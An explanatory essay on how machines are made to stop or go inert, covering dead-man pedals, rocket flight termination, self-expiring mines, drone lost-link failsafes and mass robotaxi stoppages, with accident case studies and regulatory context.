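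Routine tests could not have revealed that an unconscious driver's legs could hold the brakes off. Drivers checked the basic operation of the system every day, and every 90 days an engineer pressed the pedal until a light came on. This confirmed only that a foot could hold the brakes off.

The pedal measured pressure, which usually indicates that a driver is alert. The driver had a history of obesity and high blood fats, both warning signs of heart disease. His excess weight made a collapse more likely and also helped to hold down the pedal, so the pedal was least dependable for some of the drivers who most needed it. Stricter medical checks might have kept him from driving, but the railway's medical procedures were based on the assumption that the dead-man system was infallible.

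There was also a twist handle, which the driver could use instead of the pedal. The brakes came on only if neither device was in its set position, so the handle added another way for the train to keep running but no extra protection against a stuck pedal. By contrast, either of two relays in series can stop the machine.

The guard was the other safeguard, because he could apply the emergency brakes. He had no training in recognising a speeding train and was probably very tired. He may also have grown used to high speeds on that stretch, where at least 37 percent of trains that January had broken the limit. He realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place. The train overturned at about 117 kilometres an hour, on a curve where about 110 was enough to tip it over.

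The train crashed about 70 seconds after full power was applied, and a vigilance device could have applied the brakes in that time. A separate analysis found that the type used on another fleet would have prevented the accident. But the NSW Ministry of Transport warns that a train may get into danger before even the fastest of these devices reacts, so they cannot replace a dead-man pedal.

Investigators also found that some drivers had probably disabled the pedal deliberately by wedging a flagstick against it. All 29 cars in a random sample had matching wear marks. There was no evidence that the driver at Waterfall had done this. Drivers had complained of strain injuries from the dead-man system, which may explain some of the marks. People have a reason to disable a stop mechanism if it makes ordinary work uncomfortable.

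### Starship's late break-up

If a rocket's engines lose power, it falls with its remaining propellant on board, so making it harmless requires a deliberate act, unlike stopping a machine with a spring-loaded brake. A flight termination system uses explosives to tear the tanks open before the rocket can reach a populated area. On many rockets, a safety officer sends the command by radio, so the stop depends on the radio link. O'Callaghan recounts in the magazine *Aerospace America* how an officer terminated the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron in 2017 after losing contact with it. The company later traced the lost contact to a programming error in ground equipment.

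SpaceX's Starship carried an autonomous system instead. An onboard computer checks the rocket's flight and can trigger the explosives within milliseconds, whereas a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide. The computer also keeps working when the rocket is over the horizon and out of contact with the ground.

On 20 April 2023, Starship left its planned course on its first full test flight. FAA (2023), a letter from the American aviation regulator, states that the safety system issued a destruct command but the vehicle broke up only after "an unexpected delay". O'Callaghan puts the delay at about 40 seconds and reports SpaceX's statement that all the detonators fired as expected. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the tanks took far too long to rupture and the system needed a much longer detonating cord. He thought the denser air lower down had probably helped destroy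 the vehicle. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico, but the same failure soon after launch could have put people on the ground at risk.

The system had worked up to the last step. The computer detected the deviation and issued the command, and the detonators fired. As with the "kill confirmed" light on the Army's box, none of this showed that the machine had become harmless. If Musk's explanation is right, a spare computer or a second set of detonators would not have helped, because both sets would have had too little explosive. Duplicate parts protect against one part breaking, but not against a mistake in the calculation behind all of them.

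This mistake is also harder to catch than a welded relay. An owner can test a brake every morning, but engineers can't fire the explosives on a rocket that is about to fly. They have to test the explosives on other tanks and judge whether the results will apply to the rocket in flight.

The FAA closed the investigation with 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the safety system. SpaceX said it had made the system more reliable, according to SpaceNews. On the next flight, according to the fan-run Starship SpaceX Wiki, fires cut communication between the spacecraft's flight computers, and its engines shut down. The safety system detected that the spacecraft had broken a flight rule and triggered the explosives, and the spacecraft broke up.

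## Can a machine go inert without any signal at all?

A delivery robot could leave its depot each morning with an eight-hour timer that nobody can reset on the road. When the timer ran out, the brakes would engage, whether the server was running, jammed or switched off. The timer acts as a permission that expires and that nobody can renew, unlike a lease that a server extends every second. A battery that nobody can recharge sets a similar but less exact limit.

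Mines have the longest record with designs that go inert without a signal. Most mines cannot receive commands once laid, and those that stay live after a war can kill people for decades.

### Mines at sea

*Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) forbade countries to lay unanchored mines that explode when a ship strikes them, unless the mines became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. A drifting mine has no simple way to detect when that happens, so the obvious way to comply was to start a one-hour timer when the mine entered the water. In a two-knot current, the mine could still drift about two nautical miles in that hour.

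Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. A mine can do this without a clock by detecting that its cable has gone slack, much as a dead man's handle detects that the driver has let go. Torpedoes had to become harmless once they had missed. But a mine that stayed on its anchor could remain live for much longer, because countries at war undertook only to "do their utmost" to make such mines harmless within a limited time and to remove them when the war ended.

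The convention set no date by which countries had to convert their older mines, and it applied only if every country in a war had joined. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a history of the agreement, it has never strictly applied in any war. It also does not cover modern influence mines, which can detect a ship without touching it. The convention influenced customary law, but it provides little evidence of how well the mechanisms worked, and land mines provide better evidence.

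### How a land mine expires

The main treaty limits are in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), the part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons usually called Amended Protocol II. It defines three mechanisms for disabling a mine. Self-destruction blows the mine up. Self-neutralisation makes it inoperable but leaves it intact. Self-deactivation also leaves it intact, but works by irreversibly exhausting a part the mine needs, such as its battery.

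Self-destruction, like the explosives on a rocket, requires the timer, firing circuit and detonator all to work at the end. Self-deactivation is more like a spring-loaded brake, because the mine goes inert when its battery dies and nothing else has to happen. However, nobody can predict the exact day the battery will die, and the dead mine looks just like a live one. The two methods also complement each other. If the timer runs on the mine's only battery and that battery fails early, the mine cannot blow itself up, but it cannot work as a mine either.

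The protocol's technical annex requires both mechanisms on anti-personnel mines dropped from aircraft or fired by artillery. Makers must design and build these mines so that no more than 10 percent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must meet the same limits unless they lie in a marked, fenced area that soldiers monitor. For anti-vehicle mines dropped from aircraft or fired by artillery, the protocol requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no numerical limits.

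Suppose an army scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines that only just meet the limits. After 30 days, 1,000 of them may be unexploded. After 120 days, ten may still be live, so the batteries must have disabled at least 990 of the 1,000. The second limit applies to both mechanisms together, so self-deactivation can be less reliable if more mines self-destruct. If only 100 mines failed to blow up, the army could meet that limit with batteries that disabled 90 of them.

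### Test claims and the Gulf War

American scatterable mines were supposed to do far better than this, according to Pentagon claims set out in *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Most of the mines were set to self-destruct after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and the Pentagon said that 99.99 percent did so as intended. If one did not, its battery would die within 120 days, with a reliability above 99.999 percent. Over 14 years, testers had tried almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground and found no live mine afterwards.

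The mines are designed to expire early rather than late. According to a 1998 Army manual, each mine tests its own circuits before it arms, and about 0.5 percent fail the test and blow up at once. The rest are meant to go off at between 80 and 100 percent of the set time, so a four-hour minefield starts to self-destruct after three hours and 12 minutes. But according to the same manual, 2 to 5 percent of the mines fail to self-destruct as intended, at least 200 times the Pentagon's figure.

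The proving-ground result is still good evidence about live mines. With no live mines among 67,000, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate under those conditions was below about one in 22,000, well inside the treaty limit. The result is much weaker evidence about how many mines fail to explode, since a mine with a flat battery also counts as not live. It also provides little evidence about how the mines perform on other ground. Army manuals warn that they become less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and hard surfaces.

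In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces reported using about 118,000 of these mines. At the claimed rate, about 12 should have failed to blow up. Conventional Munitions Systems, a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait, reported finding 1,977.

The Department of Defense called the contractor's data unreliable. The contractor had counted 746 RAAM mines, an artillery-fired antitank type, although American forces had fired only 432. It had also reported evidence that mines had been used to attack an aircraft, which is not how they work. GAO replied that the department had supplied no alternative data, and that the Pentagon's own project manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and judged its records thorough and accurate.

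If the Pentagon's usage figures are right, the contractor's RAAM count must be wrong, which casts some doubt on its other counts. But the contractor's findings still conflict with the Pentagon's claimed failure rate when all the artillery mines are excluded. The contractor also found 1,046 Gator mines, which aircraft drop, and American forces reported using 116,770 of those. That is a failure rate of about 0.9 percent, even if there were no duds in any other sector or in Iraq. Some Pentagon experts suggested that American forces might have used many thousands more mines than they reported. But producing 1,046 duds at the claimed rate would have taken more than ten million mines, and American forces took about 2.2 million of all kinds to the war. Unless the contractor misidentified nearly all its Gators, the Pentagon's claimed failure rate was far too low for the desert.

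| Basis of the estimate | Mines that fail to self-destruct | Left unexploded per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon programme office | 0.01% | 1 |
| Gators found in one Kuwaiti sector | at least 0.9% | at least 90 |
| Army manual, 1998 | 2–5% | 200–500 |
| Army study of RAAM, 2000 | over 7% or over 10%, depending on the fuze | over 700 or over 1,000 |
| Treaty limit at 30 days | 10% | 1,000 |

RAAM is an antitank mine, so the treaty's percentage limit does not apply to it. The Gator figure is only a minimum, so it is not enough to tell whether the mines met the limit.

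The contractor counted unexploded mines but did not establish how many were live, so none of this disproves the claim about batteries. In a later test of another American system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but only one of the 25 duds could have exploded. But the contractor's staff treated every dud as dangerous. They reported seeing what they thought were Gators explode with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, when the batteries should have been dead for months. They suspected that the desert heat was the cause. If they were right, a dead battery stops a mine from working as designed but does not make its explosive safe.

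### The dispute over expiring mines

Critics object that an expired mine is still a problem for whoever has to clear it. In the treaty example, ten of the 1,000 unexploded mines are live, but the clearance team cannot tell which, so it has to treat all 1,000 as dangerous. American bomb disposal teams normally wait 22 days (the longest self-destruct time plus about half again as a safety margin) before they approach Gator duds, and then blow them up where they lie. The protocol requires countries to deal with leftover mines without delay once the fighting ends.

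FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, calls the distinction between persistent and "non-persistent" mines dangerously misleading. It says the GAO found that the Gulf War mines failed 150 times as often as the Pentagon had said. The ratio is about 165 using the contractor's full count and about 90 for the Gators alone. Both ratios are based on mines that did not blow up, whether or not they were still live.

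Even a mine that works as designed can hurt people when it expires. In March 2026, images appeared to show American Gator antitank mines in a village near the Iranian city of Shiraz, and Iranian state television reported several deaths. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warned that such a mine "could just spontaneously detonate" near someone unaware of it (CBS News, 2026). CBS could not verify the images, and the American command declined to comment. Human Rights Watch wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether it used the mines and how it limits the danger from those that malfunction (*US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran*, 2026).

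The military replies by comparing these mines with ordinary ones, which can stay active for years. If 10,000 ordinary mines are laid, nearly all may remain live until someone sets them off or removes them, compared with ten in the treaty example. The Pentagon (Department of War, 2025) also argues that mines slow an enemy and steer it into places where American forces can concentrate their fire, using fewer troops and munitions. It says mines that reliably expire within a suitable time reduce the risk to civilians enough to justify their use. The comparison is fair if the army would otherwise lay ordinary mines, but weaker if it would otherwise lay none. A commander may also be more willing to scatter mines that are due to expire in four hours.

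In 2022 President Biden barred American forces from using anti-personnel mines anywhere except the Korean Peninsula (Kimball and Gordaneer, 2022, *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*). The Department of War replaced that policy in December 2025 with interim rules that set no geographic limit and let regional commanders authorise mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". American forces may use only mines that self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them. This requirement also covers antitank and hand-laid mines, so it is stricter than the treaty in that respect. The interim rules apply until the secretary signs a permanent policy, and FCNL still describes them as current. The separate Mine Ban Treaty, which the United States never joined, prohibits anti-personnel mines even if they expire (Arms Control Today, *Countries Leave Mine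 Ban Treaty*).

*US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) describes trials of an autonomous version of the Volcano mine-layer, which can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres. At the failure rates in the Army manual, one full load would leave between 19 and 48 unexploded mines.

### What carries over to robots and drones

An expiry timer has no link for an attacker to jam or forge, and it works even in an underpass or after the owner has gone out of business. But nobody can stop the machine early. If an eight-hour timer were its only safeguard, a stray delivery robot could travel up to 80 miles if its battery lasted, compared with about 70 feet before braking under a five-second timeout.

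American troops met this problem in the Gulf War. According to an Army report that GAO cites, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and ground units found themselves in minefields they did not know about. Units could not switch the mines off even if they recognised the danger.

Nobody can extend the permission either. If the owner resets the timer for each 40-minute delivery, a stray robot can travel less than seven miles, but a closed road may delay a properly working robot until its timer expires, stranding it mid-delivery. Choosing the expiry time is therefore like choosing a timeout, except that it has to cover the whole job. A drone's timer must not run out in flight, so the drone should be unable to take off without enough time left to fly its route and land.

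Battery exhaustion carries over less well from mines to robots. A mine's battery runs out permanently, but a robot's owner recharges it every night, and a thief could do the same. A stray robot will eventually stop when its battery runs out, but recharging it could start it again. The stopping date is also unreliable, since a robot parked in a shed for a week may still have enough charge to drive away.

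Expiry is more useful as an outer limit on a machine that also has a link. Suppose heartbeats keep a robot running but cannot extend its permission beyond eight hours, after which someone has to restart it at the depot. Even if a faulty server keeps sending heartbeats, the robot stops when the eight hours are up.

Armed forces have arrived at a similar arrangement by starting with weapons that already expire and trying to add a link. Reports after the Gulf War recommended scatterable mines that troops could turn on and off to open a lane through their own minefield. The interim rules of 2025 allow the American armed services to buy systems that troops can activate remotely and deactivate when the threat has passed. A jammer could block the command to deactivate them, and then only a timer or a drained battery would make them safe.

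## What should one machine do when its link drops?

A delivery robot that loses its link on an empty sidewalk can brake and wait. ArduPilot, a free autopilot program for many kinds of vehicle, calls this response "Hold". According to ArduPilot's *Failsafes*, the owner of a ground vehicle can set it in advance to either hold its place or drive home after five seconds without a heartbeat signal. Even if the link returns, the vehicle continues that response until someone selects another mode.

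Holding still is harder at sea and in the air. A boat drifts when it cuts its motor, so it needs power and a working position fix to stay in place. A drone falls if it cuts its motors in flight, so before it can be inert on the ground it has to fail operational, meaning it keeps flying with nobody controlling it for the few minutes it takes to land.

Before takeoff, the same aircraft needs the opposite response, because a motor that starts on the ground could injure someone standing next to it. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* warns that a parked plane may run its motor if it loses contact with its ground station, because the software may respond as though the plane were flying. The software tries to check for this, but ArduPilot still recommends a separate switch for the motor, or taking the propeller off for ground tests.

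### Designed not to fall

Drones lose their links all the time, so engineers design them to cope. In Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Oblivion* (2024), the roboticist Robin Murphy, who has worked with drones since 2004, uses this to explain why real drones don't drop out of the sky when their link is cut, as the armed drones do in the 2013 film *Oblivion*. She compares a drone's signal with a phone's on a rural drive, which can go from four bars to none without warning. Her team has seen a few experimental or newly marketed drones fall, but never because of a lost link.

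In the earlier textbook example, a fleet of 1,000 machines with a five-second timeout made about 26 false stops a day. If each machine were a drone that fell when it stopped, the owner would lose the whole fleet in less than six weeks, and some of the drones would land on people.

Murphy also points out that if the film's drones worked like real ones, they would probably keep trying to kill the hero after he cut the link, and return home or land afterwards. Drones that photograph flooded areas already work this way, because most mapping software continues the planned route even when the operator is receiving nothing. Designing drones not to fall on people therefore makes it less certain that cutting the link will stop them.

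### Circling first, then going home

ArduPilot's software for planes responds to a lost link in two stages. If the signal from a pilot's handheld transmitter is lost for a set time, the plane enters the first stage, which ArduPilot calls a short failsafe, and by default flies in a circle. Circling changes where the plane's antenna points, which may be enough to recover the signal. If the signal returns, the plane goes back to what it was doing.

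If the link stays down past a second, longer time limit, the plane enters a long failsafe and by default returns to its launch point. Even if the signal comes back, the plane keeps flying home until the pilot changes the flight mode. Other settings let it glide, open a parachute or start a preplanned mission, and one lets a plane already on such a mission continue it.

Having two stages makes the timeout easier to choose. The plane's quick reaction is only to circle, which uses a little time and battery, and it abandons its task only after a longer loss of contact.

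A plane can also monitor heartbeats from a ground station. To cover links that fail in only one direction, one setting triggers the failsafe if the plane's radio reports that the ground station is no longer receiving the plane's messages, even if heartbeats are still arriving.

PX4, another widely used open-source autopilot, has a similar sequence. As PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* describes it, an aircraft that loses contact with its handheld transmitter waits in hold mode, then takes the action its owner selected. The guide advises keeping the timeout before hold mode short, because the aircraft keeps obeying the last stick movements it received until that timeout ends. The wait in hold mode can be longer, particularly on long flights, so that a brief interruption doesn't send the aircraft home.

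### What each response assumes

Each possible response is safe only if certain things are true when the link drops. The table sets out the main ones.

| Response | Position | Battery | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover or circle | Needed to avoid drifting with the wind | Enough to wait and still get down | Clear air nearby |
| Return home | Needed, along with a correct home position | Enough for the whole trip back | No obstacles on the way at the chosen height |
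| Land immediately | Not essential | Very little | A suitable surface with nobody on it |
| Continue the mission | Needed | Enough for the rest of the route and the return | Nothing important has changed since planning |
| Glide or open a parachute | Not essential | Almost none | Open ground wherever the wind carries it |
| Cut the motors | Not needed | None | Nobody underneath |

Returning home is the usual default. Murphy describes a drone that climbs to 200 or 300 feet, which should clear the trees, and flies straight back to where it took off. Indoors or under branches, the climb would probably cause a crash, so she would have the drone hover while the operator walks closer. She has climbed onto a pickup truck to get a signal back. She has never used the option to land on the spot, and suspects it exists for videographers who fly the drone ahead, land it, and drive to it to change the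 battery.

The battery assumption is easy to get wrong in wind. Suppose a drone with an airspeed of 10 metres a second flies out three kilometres with a tailwind of four metres a second. The trip out takes about three and a half minutes, but the trip back against the same wind takes more than eight. If the link drops at the far end with half the battery left, the drone will come down before it gets back.

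An autopilot can check only some of these assumptions. ArduPilot has separate failsafes for a low battery and for the loss of satellite positioning. After 20 seconds without a satellite fix, a plane switches to dead reckoning, which estimates position from its speed and direction. But ArduPilot's ordinary failsafes do not detect that a plane has flown too far away, is about to hit the ground or has lost a motor.

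The separate failsafes can also conflict. ArduPilot describes a case in which a plane with extra rotors for vertical landing runs low on battery far from home and begins an emergency landing. As the plane descends out of radio range, its receiver loses the pilot's signal and sends a preset command to fly home, which cancels the landing. The plane then crashes with a flat battery.

According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, if several failsafes trigger at once, the aircraft takes the most severe action, so an order to land overrides an order to return. This ranking would have prevented the crash in ArduPilot's example, provided the autopilot could tell that the radio command came from a failsafe. But the ranking doesn't depend on what is below the aircraft. Over a lake, landing would destroy a drone that still had enough battery to fly home.

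### The Predator at Nogales

Early on 25 April 2006, an unmanned Predator B crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. US Customs and Border Protection used the plane, which had a 66-foot wingspan, to patrol the Mexican border. Nobody was hurt. The crash was the first unmanned aircraft accident that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the board announced 22 safety recommendations as a result (NTSB, 2007).

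After losing its link, the plane should have climbed to 15,000 feet by itself and followed a preset route until someone restored contact. It began the route but could not climb because its engine had stopped.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) traces the stopped engine to a lever. The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a camera operator. On the console that controlled the plane, the lever's middle position shut off the engine's fuel. On the other console, the same position locked the camera's iris, and the lever normally sat there. When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control to the camera operator's console without first pushing the lever forward, a step on the checklist he hadn't used, so the transfer cut off the fuel.

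The pilot saw that the plane was losing height but did not know why. According to *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*, he and a technician then shut down the ground transmitter so that the plane would follow its lost-link routine while they worked out what was wrong.

The plane glided down behind the mountains, where the ground station's radio could not reach it. It had already turned off its satellite link to save its battery, and its automatic ignition would not work without that link. It had also turned off its transponder, so air traffic controllers could no longer identify it or see its altitude as it sank out of its reserved airspace.

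The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on the missed checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the room. The lost-link routine did not stop the engine. But recorded data showed that the second console was still working, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the fault quickly. By cutting the link, the crew gave up the best chance of restarting it. They relied on the routine to keep the plane safe when they didn't understand what was wrong with it, but the routine was designed for a healthy plane whose only problem was its radio.

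The routine had other faults that would have remained even if the engine had kept running. The plane could not land by itself, so if nobody restored the link, it would keep flying its route until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along it. The planners had no standard method for keeping that route away from people. Pilots did not know exactly where the plane would go, and one had not understood that the lost-link altitude entered at takeoff was too low for the area the plane later reached. The NTSB recommended a safe zone where a plane that never regained its link could crash, and a way to restart the engine without line-of-sight radio.

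### Aircraft that kept flying

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. The helicopter should have returned to base, as FlightGlobal (2010) reported, but it flew about 23 miles in the wrong direction, into the restricted airspace around Washington. It was still about 40 miles from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The operators moved to another ground station, regained control and landed it safely.

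The Navy blamed a software anomaly for the helicopter's failure to follow its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) tentatively gives a more specific explanation. A command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and the helicopter abandoned the routine and kept flying.

If so, a test that only switched off the transmitter might have missed the fault, because no late command would have arrived. Intermittent links are common, and they are harder to design for than links that fail completely. ArduPilot's long failsafe continues after the signal returns, which is one way to stop a stray message from cancelling the response.

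The Army lost contact with a Shadow, a 450-pound surveillance plane, almost immediately after soldiers launched it from a catapult at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, on 31 January 2017. After a search nearby found nothing, the Army concluded that the plane had probably disintegrated. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found it in a tree west of Denver, about 630 miles from the launch site and far beyond the 77-mile range of its control link.

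Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on policy for unmanned systems, told Stars and Stripes that aircraft like the Shadow can circle while they wait for a link, and that the Shadow's software can send it back to its launch point. He thought it reasonable to suppose that this emergency programming had failed and that the plane had kept flying on its last heading.

The radar track fits only part of that explanation. The plane flew east into New Mexico and then made a sharp 90-degree turn north, so it did not hold one heading. It covered about 400 miles in the first five hours and ten minutes. At that speed the whole flight would have taken a little over eight hours. The Army said a Shadow can fly for nine, so the plane may have flown until it was nearly out of fuel. The Army declined to give details while it investigated, so Scharre's account remains an informed guess.

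An aircraft can also follow its lost-link plan exactly and still crash. In January 2016 the flight computer on a U.S. Air Force Predator reset itself in flight, and the aircraft lost its link. It then began its stored emergency mission, which was corrupt and had a wrong waypoint and altitude. The Predator descended gradually until it hit the ground. This was a common-cause failure, because a single computer fault both cut the link and led the aircraft to follow a bad lost-link plan.

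As a last resort, an air force can shoot down its own aircraft, an option the owner of a delivery drone doesn't have. The Register reports that an American fighter shot down a Reaper drone over Afghanistan after it stopped responding, did not follow its lost-link procedures and headed for the border.

### Rules for flying out of sight

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised the border Predator's flights under a special certificate that included its lost-link routes. Customs and Border Protection later revised the routes without giving the new versions to air traffic controllers. When the plane went missing, the controllers could not have relied on their copies to work out where it was heading.

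Most commercial drones in the United States now fly under rules called Part 107, which make the pilot responsible for ensuring that a drone poses no undue hazard if control is lost for any reason, but do not prescribe a lost-link response. With the PX4 autopilot, operators can also choose the response. The options for a lost ground station in PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* range from shutting everything down to doing nothing.

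Much of the protection under Part 107 comes from having people watch the drone. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot or a network of observers must keep it in view throughout the flight, unless the FAA grants a waiver. If the link drops, someone can at least see where the drone is going and warn people underneath.

That protection disappears once drones routinely fly out of sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for such flights, known as Part 108, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025). The final version went to the White House for review in July 2026. Its contents were not yet public then (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). We therefore do not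 yet know what the final rule will require of a drone that has lost its link.

That requirement matters more because, under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones outside busy airspace and the most densely populated areas. A pilot might have to avoid a small drone that had lost its link and was climbing to its return height, with nobody able to move it out of the way. The FAA reopened public comment on these right-of-way provisions in January 2026. Ryan also reports that the GAO later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

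### The drones in Sydney Harbour

The aircraft described so far all lost their links. On 25 May 2026, part of a fleet seems instead to have lost track of its position during a light show at the Vivid Sydney festival. About 1,000 drones were flying over Cockle Bay, part of Sydney Harbour, when many left the formation and 89 came down. Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) reported that 83 fell into the water and six onto a boardwalk. Nobody was hurt, although a harbour worker heard drones smash onto a concrete marina 20 metres away.

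The operator, Skymagic, blamed an unforeseen change in the radio environment after takeoff. In a statement quoted by LBC (2026), it said some drones had begun failsafe landings "in response to compromised positional accuracy". It also said none had left the show's safety boundary. The head of the state agency that runs the festival said there had been no deliberate interference, Man of Many reported.

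This explanation implies that the drones detected a problem with their positions and landed as programmed. What happened to the rest of the fleet partly supports it. According to Boing Boing's *Vivid Sydney’s drone show became a drone rainstorm*, the pilots stopped the show, held the remaining drones in place and then brought the unaffected ones back. The pilots must still have had a working link to those drones, but not necessarily to the 89.

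The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has not yet settled the question. ATSB (2026) lists the accident under "Datalink" as well as "Collision with terrain", which seems to suggest a lost link. But the bureau assigned those categories while it was still collecting evidence, so they are not findings. It expected to finish its report in the last quarter of 2026.

The two descriptions may be compatible. Light-show drones often calculate their positions from satellite signals and corrections that a ground station sends by radio. If interference blocked the data link carrying those corrections, a drone could lose accuracy while the link carrying the pilots' commands still worked. Skymagic has not said whether this happened.

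A drone that has lost only its link can fly home, but one that has lost its position cannot do so reliably. In a formation of 1,000, it might hit its neighbours on the way or drift into them if it tried to hover. Landing immediately was therefore probably the least dangerous choice, even over water, although Skymagic lost 89 drones by doing so. The six that missed the water show how much the safety of this response depends on keeping people out of the area below.

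The engineers Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing failures and say far less about what an aircraft should do after one. They want autonomous aircraft to look for landing places and steer to the one that would put the fewest people at risk. The aircraft would then rely less on the assumption that whatever lies directly below is safe to land on. Their sensors and software would have to keep working through the original failure, and an aircraft that doesn't know exactly where it is would have to find its landing place by sight.

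## What happens when a whole fleet stops at once?

The Sydney light show lost about a tenth of its drones, and the pilots could fly the unaffected ones back. In the three cases below, many machines in one fleet stopped at around the same time because of something they shared. Two of the fleets carried passengers through city traffic.

| | San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | California coast, August 2025 |
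|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Waymo driverless taxis | Baidu Apollo Go driverless taxis | US Navy unmanned boats |
| Trigger | Power cut that put out traffic signals | Suspected system failure | Global outage of the Starlink satellite network |
| Number stopped | Unknown; 1,593 stops of two minutes or more | At least 100, according to media reports | About 24 |
| Duration | First complaint about 2:30 p.m.; service suspended about 7 p.m. | Nearly two hours for one rider | Almost an hour |
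| Reported harm | Ambulance delayed, fire crews blocked | Rear-end collisions and stranded riders, but no injuries | Tests interrupted |
| Cause | Backlog of requests for human help | Undisclosed by Baidu in early September 2026; reports blame the network or cloud | Loss of the satellite link |

Only the boats clearly stopped because they had lost their link.

### Waiting for an answer in San Francisco

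A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Lightsource reports that the first complaint about a stalled Waymo car came moments later, from a junction where the traffic light had gone dark. Waymo told Mission Local (2025) a little after 7 p.m. that it had suspended its service, which resumed the following afternoon.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* attributes the failure to a backlog of requests for human confirmation. The cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), that person sends advice and does not take control, and the car then typically proceeds. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the cars sent so many requests at once that some stood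 still while they waited for an answer.

Waymo does not report losing its link to the cars. When it suspended service, it directed them to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, which would have been hard without a working link to most of them. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered a wireless failure in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, but called the idea speculation and later added Waymo's explanation. A power cut can disable mobile phone masts, so a few cars may also have lost contact. But if Waymo's account is right, neither a longer timeout nor a second mobile network would have prevented most of the stops, because the cars were waiting for answers from people.

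Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote staff it has for each car, but a hypothetical example shows how a backlog like this can grow. Suppose 400 cars share ten assistants, and each answer takes one minute. On a normal day, each car requests help once in every 100 minutes of driving, so the fleet sends about four requests a minute, well within the assistants' capacity. During a power cut, each car requests help after every five minutes of driving. If all 400 kept moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only ten. The queue grows until just 50 cars are moving, because 50 cars send the ten requests a minute that the assistants can answer. The other 350 stand still for about 35 minutes each, although every car, link and assistant is working normally. To answer every request immediately, the company would need about 67 assistants, most of whom would have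 nothing to do on a normal day.

The number of stalled cars is unknown. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this probably confuses stops with cars, since Fortune reported that Waymo had hundreds of robotaxis in the city and one car could stop many times. The 1,593 stops amount to one for every four or five dark signals crossed, though traffic probably caused some of them.

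At least three of the stopped cars got in the way of emergency services. SFCTA reports that they delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and the city's first responders moved at least two of them.

The head of the city's emergency department testified at a hearing that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for such problems 31 times and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. This was a common-cause failure, because the same surge stopped the cars and made it hard to reach anyone who could move them. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company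 take its cars off the streets.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. Police said early the next morning that several cars had stopped in the middle of roads because of a suspected system failure, and that nobody was hurt. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang Zhen, 2026) cites media reports of at least 100 stopped cars, while the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026) refers to dozens.

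One rider, Lu Guanggu, told Wang's publication, Jiemian News, that his car stopped suddenly on an elevated section of a ring road. Customer service did not answer his calls. About half an hour later, the car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause. He could open the doors but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Baidu's compensation included free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers.

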